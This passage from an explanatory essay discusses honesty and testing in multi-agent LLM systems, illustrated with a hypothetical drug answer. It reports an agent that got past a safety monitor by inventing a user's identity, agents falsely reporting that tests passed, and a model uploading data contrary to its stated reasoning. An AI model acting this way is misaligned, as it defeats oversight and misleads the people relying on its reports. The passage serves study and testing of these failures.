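"The only trial in these patients, with 200 participants, found no statistically significant increase in kidney failure (relative risk 3.0, 95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 28)."

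The answer names its source, gives the uncertainty and claims nothing beyond the evidence, so it meets the pooled-information standard. A statistician will see that the trial was far too small to rule out a tripled risk. A patient will probably conclude that the trial looked for kidney damage and found none worth mentioning, so for her the answer fails the audience standard.

Every handoff inside the system had a contract, but the final answer goes to a person whose assumptions nobody wrote down. A developer can also require the system to write for whoever asked, and here a plain sentence would be enough: "This trial was too small to show whether tarvolin is safe for you." But whether an answer meets that requirement depends on how people read it, which no guarantee about the components can establish.

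### What the duties cost

The obvious drawback is longer messages. Having components pass on everything would avoid arguments about relevance, but it would defeat the purpose of summarizing. Suppose a document settles 100 yes-or-no questions, and a summary has room for the answers to 20. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible documents but only 2²⁰ possible summaries, so the average summary has to stand for 2⁸⁰ documents. Any two documents with the same summary differ on at least one question, and a system that reads only the summary can't answer that question correctly for both. A component could prevent this for every possible question only by sending a message that holds as much information as the document, in which case the lead agent could just read the document.

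The duty therefore has to depend on the user's question, but even that doesn't keep messages short. Kidney clearance matters so much in the tarvolin case because a different document reports what happens at high blood levels. A cautious reader that can't see the other documents would send nearly everything it had about the drug. The readers may be able to send less by working in two rounds. Each reader first sends a short reply with a list of the topics its document covers, and the lead agent then asks for more about topics that might matter in combination.

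Abstaining too often also makes a system less useful. If ten components each abstain needlessly on 5 percent of questions, independently, and any one of them can block the answer, the system will fail to answer 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent of the questions it could have handled. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely cautious layer could meet its safety guarantee by blocking every action. Similarly, nobody will use an assistant that replies "the evidence is uncertain" to every question, even though it will hardly ever contradict its documents.

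Strict checking can have a large effect on useful work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor stopped up to 94 percent of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent still completed fewer than 5 percent of its tasks both safely and correctly. Once blocked, the agent found other unsafe ways to proceed, such as inventing a user's identity to get past an authentication check. Another method in the survey replaced each forbidden action with a permitted one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7 to 100 percent and the share of tasks completed from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. These experiments were about safety, but an honesty checker could also offer a replacement for what it rejects, such as "no trial has settled this" for "tarvolin is safe for patients with kidney disease".

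Somebody also has to write the contracts. Engineers can express a robot's turning speed in formal logic and have software check that the parts fit together, but "what bears on the question" has no formal definition. If a model translates ordinary language into a formal one, the result may mean something else, as with theorems in Lean. In one test in the survey, GPT-4o, by now an old model, translated planning problems into a formal language. About 96 percent of its translations were well formed, but only about 25 percent were correct.

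### Testing the whole system

Since the assumptions may fail, a developer has to test for the failures that remain. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose treating dishonesty as a software defect. An "honesty bug" occurs when a model or agent that is supposed to communicate faithfully makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgment at that moment. For a claim p, let S be 1 for affirming p and 0 for denying it. There is a bug if

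S(judgment, p) ≠ S(output, p)

An agent's reasoning might include the sentence "One test failed", while its report to the user is "All tests passed." A log of the failed test would show only that the report was false. To show that it was dishonest, the tester needs evidence of what the agent judged to be true, such as its original reasoning text. Without enough evidence of this kind, the verdict is "inconclusive". Even the reasoning text can be incomplete. Xiao, Wu and colleagues cite a case in which a model tried to upload data although its reasoning had described replying without using tools.

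The definition leaves out omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence. This keeps the boundary clear, but it also means the original tarvolin answer contains no honesty bug. Requiring a system to have no honesty bugs is therefore close to the part-by-part standard.

The proposal separates tests of a model on fixed inputs from tests of a complete agent, including the software that manages its memory and tools. The two kinds of test can give different results. Software had trimmed the coding subagent's conversation, which led it to sincerely report tests it had never run, and no test of the model alone would have revealed that cause. Xiao, Wu and colleagues suggest varying how the software keeps or summarizes a failed result while holding the model fixed, but they have not yet run such experiments.

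A developer could extend this idea to any handoff:

1. Run the system on questions with known answers and save every message between components.
2. Change one thing in one message. For example, delete "the trial excluded patients with kidney disease", remove a source, or replace "probably" with "certainly".
3. Run everything after that point again, including any loops back to earlier components.
4. Compare the final answers with those from runs without the change.

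If 5 answers in 100 are wrong without the planted fault and 65 are wrong with it, the later components let most such faults through. If giving the lead agent a link to the trial report reduces the 65 to 15, the link is worth adding. Planting the same fault at each handoff in turn shows where the system is least able to recover.

When an answer is wrong, Damera and colleagues count a failure against a component only if its assumption had held until then. So a lead agent is to blame for leaving out an exclusion that was in the reply it received, but not one that never reached it.

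*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) explains that requirements about knowledge and information flow cannot be judged one run at a time, so tests also have to compare runs. A tester could ask the same question with two libraries that differ only in what they say about whether tarvolin harms patients with kidney disease. If both runs give the same reassuring answer, that answer is no evidence that tarvolin is safe for these patients, even in the run where it is true.

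Testing each model alone and predicting the group's behaviour from the results would take much less work than testing the group. *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works for moral opinions. Six models rated 90 moral statements from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of six copies of the same model that discussed each statement for four rounds. Each statement was used in its original wording and a reversed one, which gave 12 comparisons between a model alone and a group of its copies. The paper concludes that two thirds of these differed significantly, but its published figures show six clear differences and one borderline case, and most of the differences were small. Even these results may be weaker than they look, because the statistical test counted the six answers from one group as separate evidence although the members had usually come to agree.

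The discussion seems to have caused the changes, because the first model to speak in each group answered much as it had alone. The models also reacted very differently to the group. A model acting as judge attributed 62.8 percent of the relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to peer pressure, compared with 0.2 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The study used small, now old models without tools and did not measure honesty, so it can't show how often honest models make a dishonest group. But it suggests that replacing one model can change a group's behavior in ways that testing the new model alone would miss.

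Rushby notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because safety failures usually come from unanticipated interactions between components. A developer who replaces the reader model in a research assistant has the same reason to retest the whole system, even if the new model is more honest.
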